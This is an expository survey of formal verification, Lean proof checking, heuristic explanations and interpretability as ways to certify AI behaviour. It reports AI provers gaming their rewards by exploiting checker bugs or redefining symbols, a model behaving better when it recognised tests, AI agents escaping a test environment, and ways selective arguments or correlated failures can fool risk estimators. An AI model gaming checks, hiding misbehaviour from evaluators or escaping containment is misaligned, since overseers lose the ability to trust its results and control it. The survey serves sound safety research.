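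They illustrate the difficulty with a chatbot that should never give harmful advice. Whether advice turns out to be harmful depends on many facts about the world, so the specification would need a very detailed world model. The developers could instead require that the chatbot never give advice it believes to be harmful, but they would then need a reliable way to read its beliefs. People also disagree about what counts as harm in borderline cases.

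Dalrymple and colleagues suggest several ways round this. Developers can choose properties that are sufficient for safety but stricter than necessary. They can also specify the behaviour of a whole system instead of its parts, since a collision, for example, is easier to define than correct recognition of a pedestrian by a car's camera software. AI systems can look for cases where two proposed specifications give different results. Finally, it should be possible to satisfy a specification completely, so that there is nothing to gain from optimising further. This removes some of the pressure that causes Goodharting, but it doesn't help if the easiest way to satisfy the specification is to exploit a flaw in it, as M does.

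### The case against, and the reply

Hatfield-Dodds (2024), in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, objects that this framework hasn't solved the problem but "just moved it around a bit", because someone still has to show that the world model matches reality. Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software testing tool, wants formal verification to be part of a broader portfolio but would rather researchers spent their time working out directly what could go wrong. Andrew Dickson, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that most of the serious threats are too hard to specify. For instance, a genuine photograph can mislead people when someone shows it out of context, so it is unclear whether a definition of misinformation should include it.

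Both critics also discuss machines that make DNA. Dickson argues that predicting whether a new virus is harmful would require simulating an entire human body for years. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a reply by a proponent, suggests a much narrower property, that none of the virus's proteins can help it enter a human cell. This errs on the side of caution, so it would also forbid some useful gene therapies. The narrower property is easier to model but covers only one route to harm, and Dickson points out that someone could also insert a dangerous sequence into a cell's DNA directly. A commenter under Dickson's article considers the criticism a straw man, because Dalrymple and colleagues had proposed machines that provably can't make certain pathogens, a narrower goal than recognising every harmful sequence.

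The reply also describes a defence against systems that satisfy a specification while doing something harmful. If the verifier also proves that only one answer meets the specification, the AI can only give that answer or decline, which leaves it almost no room to hide anything. This could work for some engineering problems, but not for a chatbot, because almost any question has many acceptable answers. The reply concedes that guaranteed safe AI is a poor fit for chatbots because safety in natural language seems intractable to specify. Gross's example involves this kind of system, so his proposal is most useful where nobody can write a good specification, which is also where it depends most on the reader.

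### Moving to software

Developments since 2025 have mostly favoured narrower properties. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) supports research on formal guarantees but concludes that current methods can't give strong assurances about how frontier systems will behave. In November 2025, the Safeguarded AI programme at ARIA, a British research funder, dropped its plan to fund specialised machine learning and expanded its work on general verification tools. The programme's leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall, according to ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025).

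Gross similarly told Filan that, for guarantees about behaviour, it makes far more sense to prove things about an AI's outputs, such as the code it writes, than about the AI itself. Filan wondered whether this would always be possible. Aeroplanes still have pilots, he said, partly because it is hard to write software that does everything they do. But some properties of software are easy to state. When a programmer reorganises code without meaning to change what it does, the theorem to prove is that the old and new programs behave identically.

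Most software has no such reference, so someone still has to choose the theorem to prove. *Verus-SpecGym* (2026) notes that a verifier may certify an incorrect program if the specification is too weak, and reject a correct one if the specification is too strong. The paper predicts that translating people's intentions into specifications will become the bottleneck as AI systems get better at writing code and proofs. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) reports a similar problem in a large collection of security software that AI agents wrote with machine-checked proofs. The largest remaining risk was that a specification didn't match the published standard it was supposed to express. Standard test cases, trials with other software and human review caught problems that the proofs had missed. Those checks were possible because cryptography has published standards, but there is no equivalent standard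 for what counts as a harmless answer.

In *Safeguarded AI*, the ARIA programme's May 2026 thesis, Ammann accepts that trust "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions" as verification scales up. The programme is therefore funding tools that show people edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions in a specification. It is also funding research on how the people affected should decide which risks are acceptable, since even a clear specification can reflect only its author's preferences.

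"No agent escapes" is a much easier property to define than "no answer is harmful". But Kang and Kim point out that a proof of safety protects a deployed system only if that system matches the one in the proof. In July 2026, AI agents escaped from an OpenAI test environment through a package registry, the one component with limited internet access, and attacked the software platform Hugging Face. A proof that left out the registry could have been valid without preventing the escape.

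## AI-written proofs and the Lean proof checker

Mathematicians usually know exactly what they want to prove, so mathematics shows how well a proof checker withstands AI systems when choosing the theorem isn't the main difficulty. Most of the recent evidence concerns Lean, a language in which people and AI systems write mathematics for a computer to check. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes how quickly formal proof-writing has changed. An earlier formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack spheres, took about 20 years of human labour and 500,000 lines. In 2026, Anthropic's AI took 11 days to write a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that was 13 million lines long.

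### What Lean checks

Lean includes many tools for finding proofs. Any of them may contain bugs, but this matters little because every tool must produce a complete proof in a simple core language, and a small program called the kernel checks each step. If the kernel is sound, it makes no difference whether a careful mathematician or a dishonest AI system wrote the proof.

Proofs in Lean normally rest on three standard axioms. Roughly, these let mathematicians treat statements that imply each other as equal, choose an element from any non-empty collection, and treat related objects as equal after grouping them. But an author can add any other axiom, including the theorem being proved. Readers can check for this by having Lean list the axioms a proof depends on. The list also shows whether the proof uses "sorry", Lean's placeholder for a missing proof.

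The kernel certifies only that a proof establishes the formal statement. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, gives an example of a statement that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem:

aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3.

Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. This mistake is fairly harmless, because a sound checker will never accept a proof of a false statement. Mistakes that make a statement easier to prove are more dangerous. For instance, Lean's arithmetic has to return a value for every input, so it sets 2/0 to 0 and, for natural numbers, 2 − 3 to 0. A statement that accidentally relies on these conventions may have a trivial proof.

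Readers also have to check the definitions behind the statement. In October 2026, the company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. Understanding the statement requires about 5,600 lines of AI-generated definitions. The Xena post's author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the most intricate ones, and thinks the best evidence that the definitions are right is that Axiom's system proved the theorem. This is reasonable because a wrong definition would probably leave a real group off the list and make the theorem false. This reasoning wouldn't work for a theorem that a wrong definition makes easier to prove.

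### Certifying the Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, consisting of 17 million lines of Lean. The hypothesis concerns the zeta function, ζ, whose zeros are closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers. In Lean, it says that for every complex number s,

if ζ(s) = 0, s ≠ 1 and s is not −2, −4, −6, …, then the real part of s is ½.

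This statement was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, and experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) describes the project that produced the statement and a proof of Dirichlet's theorem on primes in arithmetic progressions. That proof would probably have failed if the project's definitions of its functions had been wrong.

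The day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified both the statement and the proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains what they checked:

- The statement is Mathlib's own, which people had read.
- Dozens of people compiled the code and got the same exported proof.
- The theorem that Alpöge proved is exactly Mathlib's statement. Volunteers put that statement in a separate file that depends only on Mathlib, and two programs compared it with the theorem.
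- Lean's kernel and several independently written checkers accepted the exported proof. The export contains no code that could run, so malicious code in Alpöge's files couldn't have interfered.

Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, recorded many of these checks as they finished. The proof depends only on the three standard axioms. Its copy of Mathlib is byte-for-byte identical to the official one, which rules out an altered definition of ζ. The checker nanoda took 28 minutes, and con-leche took just over three. No checker rejected the proof, but older versions of two checkers gave no verdict because they didn't support one of its definitions, and another checker reached its step limit on five of the 175,187 files. A newer version and a higher limit resolved these problems.

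Reading 17 million lines at one line per second, without sleeping, would take more than six months. The communities declared full confidence in the proof within a day and left the explanation of its new ideas for later. Experts normally come to believe a proof by understanding it, so a persuasive but false argument can mislead them. That could not have happened here, because nobody's confidence depended on following the argument.

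### Bugs in the checkers

A bug in Lean's kernel that lets through even one proof of a contradiction would make every statement provable, including false ones, because anything follows from a contradiction.

Such a bug came to light in July 2026, when Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture is that one can start with any positive whole number and always reach 1 by repeatedly halving it if it is even, or tripling it and adding 1 if it is odd. De Moura (2026) explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the kernel failed to check one part of certain definitions. Nanoda did check that part, but a week-old version had an unrelated bug that made it accept the expression hidden there. An attacker can therefore fool both checkers without finding a bug that they share. According to a release note from Lean, the exploit worked even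 with comparator, the recommended tool for checking possibly dishonest proofs.

Lean's developers produced a fix within an hour of the report, but the incident raised doubts about independent checkers. In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026) knew of no case in which one had caught an error that got past a proof assistant's kernel, and compared them to towing a spare car that breaks down too. De Moura reported two days later that an OpenAI researcher had used an AI specialised in cybersecurity to look for more bugs in Lean's kernel, and that nanoda caught all the bugs the AI found. This is evidence that a second checker helps, but the search targeted only one of the two programs, and someone trying to get a false proof accepted would look for weaknesses in both.

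It is less clear that AI systems will attack the kernel unprompted. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, reports never having seen an AI agent try to exploit bugs in Lean unless asked to. But training has already produced provers that exploit weaknesses outside the kernel.

### Provers that gamed the surrounding software

DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a language model trained to write Lean proofs, benefited from a bug in a command that searches for the next step of a proof. The command sometimes reported success even though the kernel had never checked the theorem. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, attribute at least three of the model's claimed proofs to this bug. A Lean developer quoted in the Zulip Chat Archive (2025) called it a dropped error message, not a soundness bug, because nobody could use the apparent proof to prove anything else. But a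 model whose reward depends on Lean's error messages would still be rewarded for the apparent proof.

*LongCat-Flash-Prover* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger case, in the training of another prover, with 560 billion parameters. Its success rate rose sharply after about 80 steps of reinforcement learning. The reward required the file to compile and the target theorem to keep its original wording, but the model could edit everything else in the file. An added definition can change what a symbol in a theorem means without changing the theorem's text. The team wrote a stricter check of the whole file, went back to step 80 and resumed training with the repaired reward. The table compares the two versions of the model on 1,024 training problems, and each row adds a requirement to the one above.

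| Requirement | Trained on the flawed reward | Trained on the repaired reward |
|---|---|---|
| File compiles | 97.9% | 69.8% |
| Target theorem is unchanged | 97.6% | 68.6% |
| Stricter check finds no cheating | 27.9% | 48.7% |

About 71% of the proofs that satisfied the flawed reward failed the stricter check. After the team repaired the reward and retrained the model, 29% of its apparently successful proofs still failed. The stricter check is new software that the team wrote for this purpose, so passing it is weaker evidence than matching a trusted statement and then passing several kernels.

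### Valid proofs of the wrong statement

A prover can also produce a valid proof of a faulty statement. Ammanamanchi and colleagues audited five collections of Lean problems for testing AI provers. They used programs to search for defects that a computer can prove, such as counterexamples, which make a statement unprovable, or contradictory assumptions, which make it vacuously true.

| Collection | Problems | Proven defects |
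|---|---|---|
| FormalMath | 5,560 | 141 |
| ProverBench | 325 | 208 |
| ProofNet, original | 371 | 5 |
| ProofNet, corrected | 371 | 1 |
| CombiBench | 100 | 1 |
| miniF2F, seven versions | 244–488 each | 0–13 each |

Counting a smaller edition of FormalMath, the audit found 398 proven defects in about 10,000 problems, or roughly 4 per 100. Half were axioms in ProverBench's files, which could let a prover cite what it was supposed to prove. The rate is rough because many problems appear in several versions and one problem can have several defects. It also leaves out most statements that are meaningful but differ from what their authors intended, since recognising those requires knowing the intention.

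These defects can raise or lower a prover's score. When Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected 20 impossible statements, one prover went from solving none to solving three, and another from none to two. Correcting statements that were too weak lowered the scores of the provers they tested. One miniF2F problem discussed in the Zulip Chat Archive had an incorrect formal statement, and DeepSeek's prover apparently solved it by deriving a contradiction from the assumptions.

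The same thing has happened in research. An AI system called Aristotle resolved problem 124 from the list of problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, but the formal version was weaker than Erdős had intended. Nobody noticed until the system found a valid but trivial proof, so a surprisingly easy proof is a good reason to reread the formal statement.

Sometimes a Lean proof doesn't match the paper published with it. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, some with Lean code. Xena counts 290 theorems with such code and estimates that in about 38 cases, or 13%, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered the main results, so these are not false certificates, but they would still mislead anyone who took "checked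 in Lean" to apply to the whole paper.

A Lean proof and a written proof can reach the same theorem by different arguments. In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) found that OpenAI's Lean proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, doesn't correspond to the proof OpenAI published in ordinary language. An AI translating a faulty argument can change it until Lean accepts the result. This doesn't matter to someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true, because the formal proof establishes that. But it is a serious problem for Gross's proposal to learn from proofs about networks, since people might study a readable argument that nobody had checked.

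Specifications for verified software can also be wrong. Ammanamanchi and colleagues cite industrial studies in which defective specifications caused a substantial share of the problems found during proof attempts. The developers of seL4, a verified operating system kernel, had to revise its formal specification many times to match the intended behaviour.

### Better checkers and audited definitions

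Lean's developers have responded to the kernel bugs by adding more checkers and proving properties of the checkers. De Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, describes a command that rechecks a proof with Lean's own kernel and four others. Claude wrote one of the four, con-leche, under Breitner's close supervision, along with a proof that con-leche can't accept a contradiction if ordinary set theory, with some additional assumptions, is consistent. The proof rules out programming mistakes in con-leche's checking algorithm, but not bugs in the compiler that turns the program into something a computer can run. The team therefore wrote a second version, con-ron, in a different programming language, because the same bug is unlikely to affect both compilers. Lean's original kernel checked the proof about con-leche, so relying on that proof still requires some trust in the original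 kernel.

Comparator automates the kind of statement checking that volunteers and programs did for the Riemann hypothesis. It compares the theorem in an author's files with a trusted copy of the statement and allows only approved axioms. This would block a prover that changes a theorem's meaning by redefining its symbols while keeping its wording the same, but it can't detect errors in the trusted copy.

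Auditing the trusted copy is harder to automate. Ammanamanchi and colleagues suggest having simple programs flag suspicious arithmetic, then a language model look for differences in meaning, and people make the final decision. On a set of problems with known labels, GPT-5.2 found 91% of the errors, but about three-quarters of its alarms were false. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (2026), Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues support large-scale formalisation but warn that rushing it is likely to do lasting damage. If AI systems write definitions faster than people can check them, people will have to take more statements on trust.

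### Applying this to neural networks

Lean could check the pen-and-paper arguments behind the compact proofs by Gross and colleagues, because their conclusions are precise enough to state formally.

The Riemann hypothesis is easy to certify once someone has a proof, because mathematicians agreed on the definition of the zeta function long ago and a faulty version would conflict with theorems they already know. But "safe" and "honest" have no settled formal definitions, and no comparable body of theorems exists to expose a bad proxy for them.

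A theorem about a network depends on the network's weights and the distribution of its inputs. A valid certificate may no longer apply if further training changes the weights or new users send different inputs. Developers can also train a network until it satisfies the theorem, whereas mathematicians cannot change the zeros of the zeta function to make the Riemann hypothesis easier to prove.

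## Heuristic explanations as a cheaper standard than proof

Lean's checkers can verify millions of lines of mathematics in minutes. A proof about a large language model might take far more computation, because it has to bound everything the model's parts could do together on a vast number of inputs. This gives researchers a reason to accept a weaker standard. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has developed one in detail, in which an explanation yields a best estimate instead of a guaranteed bound.

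### What a proof about a language model would cost

Gross says on AXRP that the nonlinear steps of a network are the hardest to compress. A linear step only multiplies activations by weights and adds the results, so a prover can merge two linear steps into one. Any errors that cancel between the two steps then disappear. A nonlinear function between them, such as ReLU, prevents the merge.

Suppose x lies between −1 and 1, and a network adds ReLU(x) to ReLU(−x). Each term lies between 0 and 1, so a prover who bounds them separately can show only that the sum is at most 2. But only one term can be above zero at a time, so the sum never exceeds 1. If ten layers in a row each doubled the bound like this, the final bound would be about 1,000 times too large. The prover could avoid this by treating positive and negative x as separate cases, but a layer with 100 neurons can have up to 2¹⁰⁰ combinations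 of active and inactive neurons. Even in the networks that find the largest number, which have no ReLU layers, structureless noise alone was enough to loosen the bounds from the shortest proofs.

Gross's most promising route to a proof about a language model starts from a crosscoder, the kind of stand-in network that covers many layers at once. The proof would have four parts:

1. A record of which features are active on each item in a dataset, and how strongly. Producing it takes a lot of computation, but this doesn't count towards the proof's length.
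2. The loss the model would have if the crosscoder were perfect. The prover can calculate this from the features and the model's last step, without running the layers in between.
3. The distance between each real input and the crosscoder's version of it.
4. A bound on how much the model's layers could magnify that error, and on how much the features could affect one another along the way.

Doing the fourth part separately for every item would take as long as running the model on all of them. The prover would instead send the features through the model and bound how much each pair interacts, which takes roughly

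(number of features)² × the cost of running the model once.

A crosscoder with 100,000 features would need about 10 billion runs, so the proof could take fewer runs than brute force only on a dataset with more than 10 billion items. With 10 million features, the dataset would need more than 100 trillion items. Gross had not worked out the figures for a real model, and he admitted that the crosscoder might save nothing over brute force.

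Ignoring the pairs would make the proof much shorter, but if 100 features were active at once, the prover would have to treat 99 of them as full-strength errors. Even with the pairs included, Gross expected a vacuous bound unless the number of features was close to the number of items.

Gross doesn't expect useful compact proofs about deployed models unless developers first change the models to make proofs easier. For an unmodified model, the best he can imagine is a proof that runs the model on nearly every input and merges only almost identical cases, such as two texts that capitalise a word differently. Some designs make proofs a little easier. DeepSeek-V3 has more than 600 billion parameters but uses only a fraction of them on each input, so he expects a proof about it to be about as long as one for a model with 40 billion.

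### Estimates that new arguments can revise

According to ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* (2024), proofs become unworkable for large networks because they have to cover every interaction between a network's parts, including those incidental to its behaviour. Proving that something has no hidden structure is hard even in pure mathematics. It is easy to guess that a tenth of pi's decimal digits are zeros, since nothing suggests otherwise, but much harder to prove it. ARC therefore assumes there is no structure until someone points some out. It calls the resulting account a heuristic explanation.

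Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, describe the main rule. If nobody knows of a connection between events A and B, the default estimate is

P(A and B) ≈ P(A) × P(B).

Their first example is counting pairs of primes that differ by 2. A random number up to N is prime with probability about 1/ln N, where ln is the natural logarithm. Treating "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" as independent gives about N/(ln N)² pairs below N. Someone may then notice that if x is an odd prime, x + 2 is also odd and so more likely to be prime. Together, the known corrections raise the estimate by about 30%. For primes that differ by 1, the same reasoning gives the same starting estimate. But one of any two consecutive numbers is even, so the only such pair is 2 and 3, and noticing this reduces the estimate to one pair.

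ARC has also produced a heuristic explanation of the network that finds the largest number. The explanation roughly follows the cubic proof by Gross and colleagues but estimates the error terms instead of bounding them. Its estimates are much closer to the network's true accuracy than the bounds from the proofs.

ARC doesn't expect people to read such explanations. *Competing with sampling* (2025) describes ARC's plan to write them in a formal language and have an algorithm, the estimator, turn them into numbers. An explanation could be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible. This approach gives up Gross's hope that people could learn from the explanation itself.

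### Counting surprise

ARC grades heuristic explanations by surprise accounting, which uses the formula

total surprise = surprise in the explanation + surprise that remains given the explanation.

Both terms are measured in bits. An event with probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits of surprise, so a fair coin landing heads carries one bit. The first term counts how often the explanation relies on a coincidence.

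ARC's example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight true-or-false inputs. Its two halves each read all eight inputs and feed a final gate. The circuit looks random, but it outputs "true" for all 256 possible inputs.

| Explanation | Surprise in it | Surprise that remains | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also, the NOT gates in the two halves follow a pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
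| Also, each AND in one half matches an OR in the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

Without an explanation, each output could be true or false, so each carries one bit. An OR gate gives "true" for three-quarters of random inputs, which cuts the surprise of each output to log₂(1/0.75), or about 0.415 bits. The pattern of NOT gates makes the two halves disagree slightly more often than chance, which raises the probability of "true" to 0.78125. With the last pattern, one half always outputs the opposite of the other, so one of them must be true.

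The first term guards against empty explanations. A list of all 256 outputs would leave nothing unexplained, but the list itself would contain 256 bits of surprise. Using the same unit for both terms also settles how much tightness to give up for a shorter proof, a question Gross and colleagues left open. The total also suggests when to stop looking, because there is no reason to expect a better explanation once it has fallen to the number of bits of optimisation that went into producing the behaviour.

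ARC hopes to find explanations automatically by minimising total surprise. The circuit shows why this could be difficult. Noticing the pattern of NOT gates adds 15 bits to the explanation and lowers total surprise by less than a tenth of a bit, so a search that accepted only large improvements might never reach the last row.

### True arguments that mislead

A heuristic explanation isn't sound, so an author can mislead the estimator without making a false claim. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with an estimator that has to guess the sum of 20 digits, the sixth decimal digits of √101 through √120. With no arguments, it guesses 4.5 for each digit, for a total of 90. A proof that the first digit is 5 moves the estimate to 90.5, and after all 20 proofs it reaches the true sum, 78.

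Now suppose the author wants a high estimate. Nine of the digits are 5 or more, and they add up to 60. If the author submits only the proofs of those nine digits, the estimate becomes

60 + 11 × 4.5 = 109.5.

Every argument is a valid proof, but the estimate is much further from 78 than it was with no arguments. An author who wanted a low estimate could submit the other 11 proofs and get 58.5. From the nine high digits, a sound checker could establish only that the sum lies between 60 and 159, because each of the other digits could be anything from 0 to 9. That range is correct but too wide to be much use.

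In their 2022 paper, Christiano and colleagues accept that true arguments will sometimes, by chance, move even an ideal estimator's estimate away from the true value, and that someone who searches for misleading arguments will usually find them. Someone could use surprise accounting to expose the trick with the digits only if they already knew the sum, because the remaining surprise depends on the true value. Researchers can measure a network's accuracy by sampling, but ARC most wants estimates for events too rare to sample.

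The network can also exploit the estimator. ARC's plan is to estimate the probability that a model does something catastrophic, then train the model to lower that estimate. ARC imagines a detector that flags an output only if three conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million. If the conditions are independent, the probability of a flagged output is 10⁻¹⁸, which can be estimated with about 3 million samples instead of the roughly 10¹⁸ needed for direct sampling. But if the conditions always occurred together, the true probability would be one in a million, a trillion times higher than the estimate.

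Training that rewards a low estimate could therefore favour models whose failures are correlated in ways that no argument accounts for. Certified training with sound bounds avoids this problem because those bounds never understate the worst case.

### Defences against selective argument

One defence is a condition that Christiano and colleagues set in 2022. Every informal argument that experts find convincing should have a formal version that keeps the estimate about the same even if someone also submits deliberately misleading arguments. In the digits example, all 20 proofs together meet this condition, but only because they amount to calculating the answer. At the time, the researchers believed that every existing fully precise estimator would also accept spurious arguments, and their main open problem was to find one that didn't.

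The 2024 paper adds that an estimator shouldn't be able to predict its own errors. If G(Y | Π) is the estimate of Y given a set of arguments Π, and Π′ contains some of those arguments, then

G(G(Y | Π) | Π′) = G(Y | Π′).

Before seeing the proof about √101, for instance, the estimator's best guess of its next estimate should still be 90. This would rule out some systematic biases. But the condition doesn't remove the advantage of the author who picks the nine high digits after looking at all 20. Christiano and colleagues also point out that an estimator could satisfy the equation by treating expressions of this form as a special case, which would itself be a small instance of Goodharting.

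ARC found another loophole in an early version of its matching sampling principle, the conjecture that every network has a short explanation that lets an estimator do at least as well as random sampling with the same amount of computation. In that version, the explanation could simply contain the network's average output, which the estimator would then repeat. In the corrected version, the estimator has to answer a question drawn at random from a large family, and a short explanation generally can't contain all the answers.

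The most ambitious defence is to prevent anyone who might want to mislead from choosing the arguments. In the "train and explain" version of the principle, a second algorithm follows the network's training step by step and builds the explanation alongside it. ARC thinks this can be done in about the time the training itself takes. ARC also favours watching training because most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that no efficient analysis of its code reveals more than its inputs and outputs do. If someone scrambled a network's weights in this way, studying the finished network would be hopeless.

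But the estimator doesn't check the explanation. Training might by chance select a network that behaves unusually, and the explanation could include this fact but not a short proof of it. According to ARC, allowing time for verification would multiply the estimator's running time by roughly the size of the network's parameters, which ARC doesn't expect to be feasible. Someone therefore has to trust the algorithm that writes the explanations. If developers rewarded that algorithm for reporting low risk, they would create the same incentive that the author with the digits had.

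*Obstacles in ARC's agenda* raises a different problem, which is that an explanation of limited size might leave out scheming, where a model behaves well while secretly pursuing other goals. The explanation would have to cover any scheming, even though scheming contributes nothing to the model's measured performance, without spending space on countless irrelevant details. The author didn't see how to do this. Someone at ARC later commented that the answers to most of the post's questions were much clearer in 2026 than in 2025.

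### Results on small networks

Most of ARC's results concern networks with random weights. In 2025, it reported progress on three problems. Its estimator was competitive with sampling for two of these, the probability that a random point satisfies many random linear conditions at once and the average output of random multi-layer perceptrons. ARC had only a partial solution to the third, which concerned two-layer networks with a trained second layer.

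Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) published the full work on random perceptrons in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*. Their method starts with summary statistics of the inputs, such as averages, variances and pairwise correlations, and works out how each layer transforms them, without running any inputs through the network. Tracking more complex statistics usually makes the estimate more accurate but takes more computation. They prove that the method's advantage over sampling grows in proportion to the network's width when the activation functions are polynomial, the number of layers is fixed and the target error is small enough.

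In tests on ReLU networks with 256 neurons per layer, the best versions outperformed sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers, and by 10 to 100 with four. With eight, the versions that tracked the most complex statistics did worse than sampling. The method was especially good at estimating the probabilities of rare events. Sampling 5,695 inputs gives worse estimates than guessing zero for events with a probability below about one in 5,695. With similar computation, the new method's error stayed under 30% for probabilities 100 times lower.

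These guarantees apply on average over random weights, so they provide little assurance about a trained network. When Wu and colleagues used their estimates to train a small network to imitate another, this was slightly less efficient than the usual method, possibly because the weights were no longer random. They think that handling trained or deliberately misleading networks will probably require information about how the weights were chosen or trained.

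ARC's *AlgZoo* (2026), a collection of tiny trained networks, gives an idea of how much work remains. ARC spent longest on networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a list. The smallest has 10 parameters and gets about one list in 13,000 wrong. ARC's explanation of it contains about 40 bits of surprise, about 22 of them because two pairs of numbers are almost equal. Training probably had to make them so, and ARC therefore considers the network fully understood.

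ARC more or less understands the next network, which has 32 parameters, and can estimate its accuracy about as efficiently as sampling. A third network has 432 parameters and is right 95.3% of the time. ARC worked out roughly what five of its 16 hidden neurons do but couldn't use this to produce an estimate that competes with sampling, which it would consider a major breakthrough. The idea of turning a network's structure into advice for an estimator is also at an early stage. ARC doesn't fully understand any non-trivial example, and one of its researchers writes that continued failure would be "a huge red flag". In *Returning to ARC*, the organisation's new executive director calls the programme "an ambitious bet".

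### Judging interpretability by its usefulness

Other researchers have given up on complete explanations for now. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind describe moving from reverse-engineering networks to work that helps with specific safety problems. They pick a goal that would help advanced AI go well, choose a proxy task for measuring progress with current models, and judge methods by how much they help with that task. They prefer a simple method that works to a complicated one, and see little value in lowering a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction error if nobody knows what the remaining error means.

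One of their examples comes from Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the safety report published with the model. The model showed no misaligned behaviour in an evaluation, but researchers suspected it had recognised the test. They found a direction in its activations associated with being tested. When they subtracted it, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%.

This evidence is very different from a certificate. The 8% doesn't bound how often the model misbehaves in ordinary use, and subtracting the direction may have changed more than the model's recognition of the test. But the evidence gave the researchers a useful warning that the original result was too good to rely on, without requiring a full explanation of the model.

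People can also Goodhart a proxy task. For example, a team that compares ways of stopping a model from recognising tests by how much bad behaviour each one uncovers might end up preferring methods that disrupt the model so badly that it misbehaves for unrelated reasons. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge the general risk and advise researchers to look regularly for flaws in their proxy tasks, and to change a task when it stops tracking the real goal. This is hard to detect because the goal concerns future models that nobody can test yet.

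Ayonrinde and Jaburi suggest a partial answer. They count an explanation's usefulness on other tasks as part of a virtue they call fruitfulness, which means success on observations that weren't available when someone devised the explanation. By that standard, success on a proxy task is good evidence the first time researchers try it, but weaker once they have adjusted their methods to do well on it.

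Gross also sees a place for less demanding standards. He says on AXRP that current interpretability looks "horrible" when measured by compact proofs, partly because proofs have a different purpose. Researchers are nowhere close to knowing for sure that a large network will never do something dangerous, but he thinks the field is doing reasonably well at discovering meaningful structure in what the network does.

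Weaker standards have a practical advantage because people can apply them to models already in use. Subtracting a direction from Sonnet 4.5's activations produced evidence about a commercial model, while ARC was still struggling to explain a model with 432 parameters. A developer who has to decide whether to release a model can't wait for a proof that may never be feasible. But a test like the subtraction would become much less informative if the developer trained the model until it passed.

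## The names people give to verified parts

A stricter standard of proof has no effect on the names of an explanation's variables, because no proof or causal test depends on them. Yet most readers draw their conclusions from these names.

### Renaming a variable

Suppose a language model sometimes answers a question and sometimes replies "I don't know". An explanation of this behaviour defines a variable,

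honesty = a − b,

where a and b are two activations in an earlier layer. It then claims that whenever honesty is above 1, "I don't know" outscores every other reply by at least 3 points. A verifier proves this for every question in a large set. Many readers would conclude that the model admits ignorance because it is truthful.

If we replaced "honesty" with "fear of being caught" throughout, the verifier would prove the same inequality, with the same bound and number of operations, and every ablation would give the same result. But readers would now suspect that the model bluffs when it expects nobody to check.

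An author under pressure to persuade can therefore choose flattering names, because they don't break the proof as a false step would, or lengthen it as an extra step would. An alignment map also gives an author a lot of freedom, but it has to pass intervention tests, and names do not.

The computer scientist Drew McDermott warned about such names in 1976, when programmers wrote AI systems by hand. His paper focused on three mistakes, one of which was "wishful mnemonics", according to the programming magazine Dr. Dobb's. He wrote that a researcher who calls a program's main loop "UNDERSTAND" may "mislead a lot of people, most prominently himself", as quoted in *Wishful Mnemonics* (2023). He recommended calling it "G0034" and seeing whether anyone could be convinced that G0034 implements some part of understanding.

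Features in a trained network arrive with names like G0034, and people add the meaningful ones afterwards.

### Labels based on examples

A sparse autoencoder can have tens of thousands of features, so researchers usually automate the naming. A program collects the texts on which a feature is most active, and a language model writes a label for what they have in common. A second language model then uses the label to predict when the feature will be active. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) describes two common tests and finds that the set-up of this process accounts for most of the variation in scores. In simulation, the second model predicts the feature's activation on every token, and the score is the correlation with the real activations. In detection, it decides only whether a whole text activates the feature. In a third test, fuzzing, it judges whether marked tokens in a text fit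 the label.

Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, checked whether a high score requires a good label, using data that included 1,001 public fuzzing runs for 500 GPT-2 features. The language models that judged the labels were 83.8% accurate, compared with 50% for guessing. A rule that counts the marked tokens without using the label was 96.9% accurate. It works because the software marks an average of 3.6 tokens in texts that don't activate the feature and 1.9 in texts that do. The rule requires knowing how many tokens the software marks in the non-activating texts, but a version without this information was still more accurate than the language models on 500 new features (90.2% versus 84.4%).

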